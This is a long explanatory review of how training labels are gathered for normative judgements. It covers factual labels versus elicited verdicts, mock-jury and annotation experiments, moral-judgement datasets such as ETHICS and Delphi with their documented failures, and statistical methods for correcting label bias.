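The pattern across the four codes does not fit the suggestion well. The dress code and the forum guidelines cover what a person is wearing or has written, so a mistake there would seem most likely to hurt someone's feelings or reputation. Yet the gap was larger for meals and dogs. A dog's owner has something to lose, but taking a dish off a school menu seems unlikely to hurt anyone much.

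Participants may also have thought some of the rules too strict. A dog can be large and still look suitable for a flat. Someone asked about its size will say that it is large, but someone asked whether it violates the pet code may consider what the code is for and let the dog stay. Answering "no violation" then doesn't mean that they doubted the dog was large. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about a test of language models' grasp of cultural norms, in which a single answer covers both whether a norm applies and whether the conduct conforms to it. Asking people separately whether the rule should cover this dog would help to distinguish reluctance to condemn from disagreement with the rule.

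### Jurors and rules with several parts

By contrast, asking about facts made mock jurors more lenient in several experiments. Simon and Mahan played a recording of a murder trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. Half of each group voted guilty or not guilty first. The other half estimated the chance that the defendant had committed the act before voting.

| | Voted guilty when asked for a verdict first | Voted guilty when asked for a probability first |
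|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 51% of 37 | 38% of 32 |
| Students | 20% of 44 | 9% of 44 |

The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that making an estimate makes people more cautious. The groups were small, and either difference could easily be due to chance, although both are in the same direction.

Unlike in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, all the jurors knew they were judging a defendant, and all of them voted. Nobody used a rule to convert their factual estimates into verdicts. Such a rule might have produced harsher results. Students who estimated first and then acquitted put the chance that the defendant did it at 4.6 in 10 on average, so some of them may well have thought it more likely than not. A rule of convicting whenever guilt is more likely than not would have overturned those acquittals.

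*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) compares verdict forms that American civil courts use. Jurors giving a general verdict say which side wins, while jurors giving a special verdict answer questions about the facts and the judge works out who wins. A special verdict is therefore very close to a factual label plus a rule. In an experiment with 267 mock jurors and a written defamation case, those who gave a general verdict were more likely to find for the plaintiff than those who gave a special verdict. A second experiment, in which 292 people deliberated in groups, had a similar result, although its special verdict form also asked for reasons.

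So factual questions led to fewer findings against the accused party here and to more in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, probably because the rules combine facts differently. An item breaks the meal policy if it has any of three features, so each extra question is another chance to find a violation. A plaintiff usually has to prove every element of a claim, so the claim is more likely to fail when jurors are asked about more elements. If a claim has four elements and jurors accept each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 52% of them will accept all four.

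So factual labels won't always be harsher than verdicts. When a rule requires several features at once, like the earlier forum rule on threats, factual labels could indicate no violation where people who were asked for a verdict would find one.

This explanation doesn't cover all the jury research. *Diverging Decisions?* also describes a 1990 experiment by Wiggins and Breckler in which the form of the verdict made little difference to who won, although jurors who gave special verdicts awarded higher compensation. In a more recent experiment by Avani Sood on a criminal case, leading people through a series of questions to a verdict produced more acquittals. In a second experiment, about a mercy killing, the verdict format affected the outcome if the defendant was Christian but not if he was Muslim.

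American courts haven't settled on one method either. Sood (2023) explains in *Reaching a Verdict* that criminal courts have long rejected special verdicts, partly to protect the jury's power to acquit someone whom the law would convict. On that view, the gap between the facts and the verdict is deliberate, and a model trained on factual labels would remove it. Yet when Sood surveyed more than 1,600 people, most groups, including defence lawyers but not prosecutors or judges, favoured special verdicts in criminal trials on average. In the fraud trial of the entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes, the jurors had to give general verdicts, so they photocopied one juror's checklist of the criteria for each charge.

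### Personal opinions and detailed guidelines

A question about a rule can still leave people free to use their own standards. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims a dataset can have. Descriptive annotation surveys what different people believe, so disagreement is useful information. Prescriptive annotation requires everyone to apply one written standard, so disagreement means that the guidelines are unclear or somebody has misapplied them. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

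To illustrate the difference, they divided 60 annotators at random into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
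| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. The control group, which was asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition, agreed no more than people asked for their feelings. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also found that adding specific criteria raised agreement on 400 tweets.

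Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for personal opinions, while Balagopalan and colleagues use it for answers about facts. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both paradigms in Röttger and colleagues' experiment are descriptive in this second sense, because even the prescriptive group only said whether a post was hate speech and didn't judge whether it violated a policy. The distinction is fine, since deciding whether a post meets written criteria is close to deciding whether it breaks a rule. The main difference is that the first judgement doesn't find anyone at fault.

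The two experiments also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues report how often annotators agreed but not how often they called a post hateful. Their agreement figures imply a similar split between the two answers in all three groups, roughly 80 to 20 in the descriptive and control groups and 83 to 17 in the prescriptive group. If so, the guidelines greatly reduced disagreement without making the labels much harsher or milder overall.

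For the meal and pet judgements, Balagopalan and colleagues gave people codes with three short clauses, which are more like the control group's brief definition than like detailed guidelines. Clearer guidance on how many chips are "significant" might have left fewer doubtful cases and so narrowed the gap between factual labels and elicited verdicts, though neither experiment tested this.

### What models learned from the two kinds of label

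Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label, using an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 for the pictures and a language model called ALBERT for the comments. They tested all the models on items held back from training, and counted the verdicts of people who had been asked for one as the correct answers. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate on all four sets and condemned more items that those people had allowed. For comments, the difference in accuracy was significant in some tests but not others.

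The ranking is unsurprising, because the test labels were elicited verdicts. If the researchers had used factual labels as the correct answers, the ranking would probably have reversed, much as happened when Defrance and colleagues replaced guesses about pupils with the pupils' real results. The models trained on elicited verdicts would then have looked too lenient.

Switching from elicited verdicts to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data, or removing 50% to 95% of that data. For comments, changing the question improved accuracy more than changing the model, a choice developers put a lot of effort into. Replacing ALBERT with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1% when both were trained on factual labels, while training ALBERT on elicited verdicts instead improved it by 5.5%.

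A shift of 10 or 20 points in the labels does as much damage as 40% noise because random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, while errors from the shift tend to go in the same direction. If the share of people condemning a meal rises from 40% to 60%, a majority now condemns it, and the same will happen to most meals like it.

Kern and colleagues' layouts had no comparable effect on models. A model trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on those from another. The choice between facts and verdicts seems to change the labels in a way that a model can learn, whereas much of the variation between layouts may be too irregular for a model to learn.

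The increase in predicted violations was also fairly similar for one pair of groups the researchers compared. In a preliminary analysis, models trained on factual labels predicted more violations than models trained on elicited verdicts, by 13.5 points for comments that mention men and 14.6 points for those that mention women.

The researchers paid participants about $24,000 for some 480,000 labels, or roughly five cents each, and paid only slightly more for verdicts than for factual answers. Collecting verdicts in the idealised settings they recommend would cost far more. A cheaper option is to train a model on factual labels and then continue training it on a small number of elicited verdicts. According to MIT News, the researchers hoped to study this next. Other researchers have begun to ask language models factual and normative versions of the same question, as in *Beyond Demographic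 Discrimination* (2026).

### Experts and real laws

Mechanical Turk workers applying an invented dress code have no training in it and no experience of its consequences. The researchers told MIT News that they wanted to run a similar study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. Other studies have used lawyers and real laws, but none repeats the full comparison.

The closest experiment is by Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, and it used the German criminal law against incitement to hatred. Volunteers invented hateful posts, because prosecutors would have been obliged to investigate real ones. German prosecutors judged 156 of these posts using their legal training. Laypeople read the text of the law and gave their own verdicts. Laypeople also answered simpler questions, such as whether the post targeted a protected group and whether it incited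 hatred or violence, and the researchers derived a verdict from the answers.

The prosecutors agreed well with one another, and the laypeople who gave verdicts straight from the law agreed poorly. Breaking the law down into questions made laypeople more consistent and brought them closer to the prosecutors. Factual labels were therefore better than laypeople's verdicts for reproducing what a prosecutor would decide. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the elicited verdict as arguably the right output, but this result suggests that whether it is right depends heavily on who gives it. Zufall and colleagues report only agreement, so we can't tell from their study which method led people to judge more posts illegal.

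They also built models on a larger set of about 1,000 posts, 40 of them punishable. One model learned to predict directly whether a post was punishable. The other approach used separate models for the simpler questions and used the legal rule to combine their answers. The direct model found 28% of the punishable posts, and 69% of the posts it flagged were punishable. The combined approach found 43%, but only 41% of its flags were correct. The direct model therefore raised roughly 5 false alarms, compared with 25 for the combined approach.

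The approach based on facts was again harsher, even though this law requires several conditions to hold at once. The difference came from the separate models' own mistakes. Two of them barely worked because their training data contained only 14 positive examples each. People's reluctance to condemn can't explain the difference, because both approaches learned from the same annotations, in which a legal expert settled disagreements.

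Lawyers don't always agree with one another either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts read Greek, Italian and British law and disagreed about whether some tweets were prosecutable. Unlike the other two, one expert judged a tweet prosecutable after considering its timing, the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the Mexican border. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students first said whether a post violated a legal definition and then gave more detailed labels. No comparison group answered only the factual questions, so the study can't show whether legal training reduces the difference between factual answers and verdicts.

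None of the experiments with annotators, including Balagopalan and colleagues', tested recorded decisions. The German prosecutors come nearest because they make such decisions at work, but they were judging invented posts and had nobody to charge. So we can't assume that people at work are as lenient as the participants who gave verdicts. If an employer penalises missed threats, letting a post pass is worse for the moderator, which raises B and lowers the threshold A/(A + B). The moderator may then remove more posts than factual labels would mark as violations. Researchers could test this by taking posts from a platform's log and having similar moderators label them again, some answering factual questions and others giving a verdict, with no consequences attached to their answers.

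## Surveys of moral verdicts collected for training

Almost anybody can give a moral verdict, so researchers can collect far more than they could from judges or prosecutors. Since 2020 several teams have built training sets by describing everyday situations in writing and recording what people thought of the behaviour. Most of these labels are elicited verdicts, like the ones Balagopalan and colleagues collected about dogs and school meals, except that people usually answer by their own standards instead of applying a written rule.

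### Four datasets

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects social rules, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am," that crowd workers wrote in response to 104,000 one-line situations. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses the Reddit section "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were at fault. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a test of how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. The table describes one of its five parts, on commonsense morality. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) merges material from these three datasets and two others into the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for a model called Delphi.

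| Dataset | Situations | Question | Who answered | Answers per item | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Titles of Reddit posts and advice-column letters, sentences from short stories | Which rules of thumb apply here, and how good or bad is the action in each? | Crowd workers | One to five rules, with repeat ratings for some | Conflicting rules stay in |
| Scruples, stories | 32,766 Reddit posts | Who is in the wrong: the author, the other person, everybody or nobody? | Forum members | Median of eight | The full count of votes stays in |
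| Scruples, pairs | Actions from those posts, paired at random | Which action is less ethical? | Crowd workers | Five, plus five more for test items | The full count stays in |
| ETHICS, short | Written by crowd workers | Is this something the narrator clearly should not have done? | Other crowd workers | Five | Items stay in only if four agree |
| ETHICS, long | Reddit posts | Was the author in the wrong? | Forum members | At least 100 votes | Posts stay in only if 95% of votes agree |
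| Commonsense Norm Bank | The datasets above and two more | No new question | The original annotators | As in the originals | Original labels carried over |

These questions differ. Forbes and colleagues told workers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", their example lists four rules, including "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge." None of the four settles whether this punch was wrong. A rule's label is a verdict on a general kind of action, and someone would still have to weigh the rules against one another to judge the case.

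In ETHICS, the intended label came before the scenario, the reverse of the usual order. Workers wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

The Reddit votes don't quite fit the definition of an elicited verdict, because forum members were answering the person who posted the story, not a researcher. The voters also heard only one side. One poster described shutting the door on a salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested", and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. In a sample of the Scruples data, 54% of votes blamed the other person and 30% blamed the poster. People may be more likely to post when they have a good case, or they may tell the story in a way that favours them.

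### What happens to disagreement

Lourie and colleagues keep the spread of votes because they want a model to predict when people will be divided. But the median story has eight votes, so the spread is only a rough estimate. If a community is evenly split between two answers, eight random voters will divide 6–2 or more lopsidedly 29% of the time, making the story look much less controversial than it is.

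They also change the model's output. When an ordinary classifier outputs 0.5 for "the author is wrong", this can reflect either uncertainty about what people think or a confident prediction that half of them would condemn the author. The modified version outputs a positive number α for each answer. The predicted share for an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means more certainty about that share. With two answers, values of 1 and 1 make every split equally likely, while 50 and 50 concentrate the probability near an even split.

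Hendrycks and colleagues remove disagreement instead, but one of the two filters in ETHICS is much stricter than the other. A post needs 95% of at least 100 votes, so it is unlikely to be controversial. A short scenario needs only four matching answers out of five, and one on which people are evenly split would get at least that many 37.5% of the time. Probably few such scenarios reached that stage, since workers were told to write clear ones.

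High accuracy on a filtered dataset therefore shows little about hard cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 posts on which voters were split roughly evenly and checked whether models were less confident about these than about the clear ones. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories as ETHICS, also leaves out examples on which its annotators were split.

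The filter also affects comparisons between countries. The majority answer among workers in India matched the ETHICS label on 93.9% of the short test items, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the differences came from unfamiliar idioms. But English-speaking workers from the United States, Canada and Britain had already agreed on these items. Disagreement between the countries could be much greater on the items that the filter removed.

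### From a worker's rule to Delphi's answer

Social Chemistry workers write the rule about the blender, separate the action, "running the blender at 5am", from the judgement, "it's rude", and rate how bad the action is. Jiang and colleagues use this material to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. The action is the model's input. They convert the rating into one of three classes (positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual), and the model learns to reproduce that class along with the written answer, "it's rude". Software turns the action into a question, adds the original situation as context and varies the grammar. It also reverses the rule to produce a false statement, such as that running the blender at 5am is fine, which the model should learn to reject.

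Much of the Norm Bank's size comes from rewriting. About 1.45 million of its 1.67 million examples come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, roughly five per rule. Rephrasing helps a model handle different wordings but adds no new opinions.

Jiang and colleagues inferred some of the other labels from tasks that didn't ask workers for a verdict on the item. For one source, Moral Stories, workers wrote a moral and an immoral action for the same situation, and Jiang and colleagues labelled these "good" and "bad". For another, workers marked whether social media posts were offensive or lewd. Jiang and colleagues then applied a rule that posting anything offensive or lewd is bad, so these are factual labels and carry the risk of harshness found in the experiments on factual questions. For both sources, the researchers also derived the wording of the answer from the class.

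### Accuracy and failures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful for learning how to read such scores.

Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two human evaluations, in which three crowd workers judged whether each written answer was plausible and the majority decided. A plausible answer need not match the original label. When Delphi had to pick one of three classes, it matched 80.4% of labels, while always choosing the most common class would have matched 40.6%. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of two automatic scores from a test in which it was given no examples. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples and people graded its answers the same way as Delphi's, it scored 82.8%, which reduces Delphi's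 lead from about 33 points to about 10.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors to Delphi's website got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers soon after its launch in October 2021. The developers added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept a set of conditions before using the site. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. The site received over four million queries, so an error rate of one in a thousand would have given people over 4,000 bad answers to share.

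Jiang and colleagues documented many of Delphi's errors themselves. It rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs" and torturing a cat as acceptable "if others don't see it". It rated practising drums as okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. In Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they say that Delphi did poorly on unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

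Delphi judged genocide to be fine if it creates jobs, a verdict that a crowd worker is very unlikely to have written. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's tendency to respond to innocent phrases that usually accompany good actions. Other errors reflect the people who supplied the labels. For example, Delphi treated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The researchers acknowledge that its norms are mainly those of the 21st-century United States.

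A test of Delphi for prejudice combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". The test counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as homeless people, but with none of those about gender or sexual orientation.

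Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. "Have the right" can describe how people are actually treated, so some of the apparent prejudice may have been a description of the facts. The test is also easy, because its statements are among the most widely endorsed moral claims. A model could pass it and still judge the same behaviour more harshly when a poor person does it.

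The researchers then collected about 200,000 more answers to questions that the public had asked, many of them about race, gender and other identities. A version trained with these answers disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements and was about as accurate as before on the Norm Bank.

### The argument over averaged opinion

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that better data would not solve the project's problems. They argue that a model's answer of "it's wrong" is a claim about what people ought to do, whatever its makers intended. Such a model can at best reproduce the opinions of the people in its training data. Its training therefore makes the average view the standard of moral correctness, even though average views can be terrible. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

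They compare this with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was very close to the true weight. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but they say that morality has no such measurement and that societies change their moral views through argument and dissent. When a model issues the majority's verdict, there is nobody to argue with, because the crowd workers who supplied the judgements don't know how the model will use them and no particular person vouches for the answer.

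Talat and colleagues also object to the data. Delphi gave negative verdicts on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and on Mormons drinking coffee, but the first verdict is medical advice and the second applies a religious rule. They also found no evidence for the claim that the judgements were diverse. One of their criticisms may be slightly inaccurate, because they describe a majority vote of three workers as the source of the gold labels. In the revised Delphi paper, those workers grade the model's answers, and the training labels come unchanged from the older datasets.

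"Average" is also imprecise, because most Norm Bank examples began as one person's rule, so there were few votes to average. The model combines judgements by learning what people tend to say about similar actions and giving the most likely answer. If 55% of workers would call an action rude, the model can output "it's rude" every time, which is the threshold effect that Blum and Stangl described for biased labels.

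Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and people don't read its results as commands. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but it is less convincing for the model's answers, because a survey reports what share of people disapprove, whereas Delphi's output was just "it's wrong". They leave answers that show the spread of opinion to future work.

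Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgements can't produce a coherent set of norms. Jiang and colleagues reply by citing reflective equilibrium, a method they trace to John Rawls, in which moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together. That is right about philosophy, but nobody revises judgements during Delphi's training, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way this method requires.

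The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. Jiang and colleagues say that crowdsourced morality can reflect prejudices the crowd shares, and that general principles of justice should correct it. They also say that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether people can be kept from using a system as an authority when it looks like one.

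The work appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions, according to its abstract, and a disclaimer on a research website does not change that.

### Choosing between two outcomes

Asking people to choose between options avoids some of the trouble with words like "rude" and "wrong". The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, such as killing its passengers or killing pedestrians. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives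 over fewer, and young people over old. Visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned such choices into a procedure for new cases. They describe each outcome by a list of features x, such as how many people of each kind would die, and give each voter a list of weights β. The voter's score for an outcome is β·x, meaning each feature multiplied by its weight and added up. The chance that the voter prefers x to y is

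Φ(β·x − β·y),

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability, with a difference of zero giving one half.

In an invented example, a voter's weights are −1 for each adult killed and −1.6 for each child. Killing two adults scores −2 and killing one child scores −1.6. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that this voter will choose the child's death about 66% of the time. Fitting the model finds the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most likely. The researchers then average the weights of all voters and select the outcome with the highest score.

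"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" used 18.2 million choices by 1.3 million people, or about 14 choices each. That is too few to estimate one person's weights accurately when the scenarios involve 20 kinds of character, but random errors largely cancel out when the weights are averaged across people.

Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two voters lean towards outcome y by 0.3 each, and a third favours x by 1.5. The average favours x by 0.3, although two of the three would usually choose y. A large weight in this model means that the voter answers consistently, so averaging gives more influence to more consistent voters. Talat and colleagues put the Moral Machine in the same category as Delphi, since both are based on the assumption that machines will make ethical decisions that people would otherwise make.

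### Who gets the kidney

The same method is easier to defend when an algorithm already has to rank people. Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing but incompatible donor by arranging for each donor to give to another donor's patient. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, and the software needs some way to choose between them.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked people which facts about patients should count. They then had participants choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. Each of these three traits had two possible values, which gave eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs.

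To get from choices to weights, they gave each kind of patient a score s such that the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If 80% of people choose A over B, A's score must be four times B's. If 75% choose B over C, B's score must be three times C's. A's score is then 12 times C's, and the formula predicts that 12 people in 13, or 92%, will choose A over C. Real answers won't fit perfectly, so the researchers look for the scores that best fit all the pairs. The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps, so the public's preferences never reduce the number of transplants.

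In simulations, using the scores substantially changed which kinds of patient got kidneys. Almost all of the effect came from the order in which the scores ranked patients, rather than from their exact size. Imprecise survey answers are therefore less of a problem for the method, as long as they are good enough to get the order right.

### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how steady such answers are. In ten sessions over two weeks, they asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney, changing only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though individuals varied widely. Changes were more common when people took longer or found the decision difficult.

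If a person gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a model that has learned all of their usual answers will still match only 85% of their answers in a new session. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out across a large sample, but they also affect how much each person counts. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, a person who chooses the younger patient 98% of the time gets about twice the weight of one who does so 85% of the time, even though the second person may have thought harder about a difficult choice.

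Goldberg could compare his psychologists' judgements with patients' diagnoses, which let him show that inconsistency made them less accurate. There is no similar record of who deserved the kidney, so when someone changes their answer, a researcher can't easily tell whether they made a mistake or reconsidered. Replacing both answers with the person's average treats every change of mind as noise.

Interviews give some idea of how people reach their answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained their kidney decisions. They weighed the same facts differently and used different ways of deciding, including shortcuts to simplify complicated comparisons. Some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence in their decisions, for example because they wanted more information.

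A weighted sum is a poor model of how some people decide. A person might ignore age unless one patient is decades older, and then decide on age alone. A model that adds up weights would give each year some importance, so it would get both close and extreme cases slightly wrong. It would also record an unsure answer as an ordinary choice. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that two people can give the same answer for reasons that would lead them to disagree on another case.

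### Verdicts without a workplace

Asking people directly for moral verdicts removes the workplace pressures that make recorded decisions suspect, but it also removes the reasons to decide carefully. A transplant doctor who passes over a patient may have to explain the decision to the family, while a survey participant who makes the same choice moves on to the next pair of patients.

The surveys also describe cases in little detail. Social Chemistry's situations are one sentence long, and the kidney studies reduced patients to a few facts. This keeps irrelevant details such as a patient's looks from influencing the answer, but it also leaves out details that would matter to anyone making the decision. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and others in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The answers on paper might be more thoughtful,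 but a model trained on them would learn what people approve of when they read about an act, which may not be what they would do or defend in the situation itself.

The respondents are also unrepresentative of the general population. Reddit's users are younger and more often male, and the crowd workers behind Delphi's source datasets were mostly white and North American where demographics were recorded. Researchers can recruit a more representative sample or give more weight to underrepresented groups. But adding respondents doesn't supply facts missing from the case description, and even with a longer description, their answers would have no real consequences. Panels that hear evidence and discuss a case could help with the missing facts, but each label would cost much more.

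## Tests of correcting labels already recorded

Careful new verdicts cost so much that a developer with an archive of biased decisions may be able to afford only a few, or none. Researchers have therefore tried to train better models from existing labels by giving some examples more weight than others, constraining the model's decisions, predicting a different item from the same records, and limiting the model's inputs. All of these methods need an assumption about how the recorded labels differ from the right ones, because the difference can't be worked out from the labels alone.

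### Reweighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine a decision-maker who wants to label people accurately but is biased against some group. They assume the recorded labels are as close to the right ones as that amount of bias allows. Given their measure of closeness and the simplest kind of bias, this means the bias multiplies the odds of a "yes" by the same number for everyone in the group.

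Suppose that number is one quarter. Applicants with an 80% chance of deserving a "yes" have odds of 4 to 1. The bias cuts these to 1 to 1, so they get a recorded "yes" 50% of the time. Applicants with a 50% chance get one 20% of the time. If training counts each "yes" from the group four times as heavily as each "no", the model's predictions return to 80% and 50%. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the correct labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. The method doesn't change any labels, which they consider an advantage because the law may treat training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

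The developer doesn't know the size of the bias, so the algorithm infers it by assuming that the right labels would satisfy some standard of fairness, for example that the group gets a "yes" as often as everyone else. It trains a model, measures how far the group's rate falls short, gives the group's "yes" labels more weight and trains again, until the gap closes. If a smaller share of the group than of everyone else merits a "yes", the algorithm will overcorrect.

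Jiang and Nachum compared their method with others on five standard datasets, using four definitions of fairness. Their method came closest to the chosen definition in 15 of the 20 comparisons, but usually made more errors than an uncorrected model. On data about communities' crime rates, equalising the predictions raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. They counted errors against the recorded labels, so the extra errors could mean either that the model no longer reproduced a bias in those labels or that it had got worse.

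The second explanation is more likely for one of the five datasets, Adult, which labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men in the dataset earn more than that, compared with 11% of the women. Unfair pay may explain the gap, but it is still a gap in what people earn, not a labeller's mistake. A method that assumes correct labels would show equal shares of men and women above $50,000 will predict women's incomes less accurately.

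Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2" and left the test labels alone. A model trained on the altered labels got 88.2% of the test digits right, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the original labels. Reweighting raised the score to 96.2%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. But the researchers had given the algorithm the correct share of 2s, one tenth. A bank that wanted to correct prejudiced loan decisions would need to know what share of the disfavoured group merits a loan, but its records don't contain that figure.

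Whether reweighting can correct biased labels depends on the form of the bias as well as its size. In Blum and Stangl's model, labelling bias multiplies probabilities instead of odds. If labellers reject 40% of the deserving, an 80% chance of a "yes" becomes 48% and a 50% chance becomes 30%. No single weight can correct both, because counting each "yes" about 4.3 times restores the 80% but turns the 50% into 65%. Weights that balance the old data also may not suit new applicants, as Amsterdam found when its reweighted welfare model became biased in the opposite direction.

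### Constraining the model's decisions

When a model uses a threshold, moderate labelling bias can cause it to reject a whole group. Blum and Stangl prove that a constraint called equal opportunity can prevent this. It requires the model to accept the same share of deserving people (the true positive rate) in each group. The developer looks for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the biased labels while satisfying the constraint on those labels.

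In this model, a developer can check a fairness constraint even on labels they believe are wrong, because the labellers reject deserving members of group B at random. Those who keep their positive labels are therefore a random sample of the group's deserving members, and a classifier will accept the same share of the sample as of all deserving members.

In an invented example, there are 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. The best classifier would accept half of each group, and is wrong about a fifth of the people it accepts and a fifth of those it rejects. Labellers reject 40% of the deserving members of group B. Measured against the recorded labels, three classifiers perform as follows:

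| Classifier | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Total | Recorded positives accepted in A | Recorded positives accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 160 | 64 | 224 | 80% | 80% |
| Best for A, rejects all of B | 160 | 60 | 220 | 80% | 0% |
| Rejects everyone | 400 | 60 | 460 | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects all of group B, because doing so makes four fewer mistakes. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which adds 240 mistakes in A, so training selects the best classifier instead.

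The proof has several conditions:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same share of each group merits acceptance (equal base rates) | The best classifier has different true positive rates in the two groups, so the constraint forbids it |
| The features predict merit equally well in both groups | The constraint forbids the best classifier for the same reason |
| Labellers reject deserving members of B at random | The remaining positives are no longer a fair sample of the deserving |
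| Group A's labels are correct | The constraint holds B to a distorted rate |
| The model can tell the groups apart | It can't apply the best classifier for each group |
| Group A is large enough and merit is predictable enough | Rejecting everyone can make the fewest mistakes |

The last condition has an exact form. Let r be group B's share of the population. As before, η is the best classifier's error rate and ν is the share of deserving members of B whom labellers reject. If labelling bias is the only problem, the best classifier wins when

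(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, the left side is 0.47. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong about less than a quarter of people, the condition holds however prejudiced the labellers are, as long as they don't reject every deserving member of B.

Equal base rates are harder to guarantee. Suppose the best classifier would accept only 40 of the 200 people in group B, and is still wrong about a fifth of those it accepts and a fifth of those it rejects. Then 32 of the 40 people it accepts are deserving, and so are 32 of the 160 it rejects. Its true positive rate is 50% in B and 80% in A, so the constraint excludes this classifier even if every label is correct. This explains the earlier finding that the method could fail with 30,000 simulated examples when the groups differed in merit.

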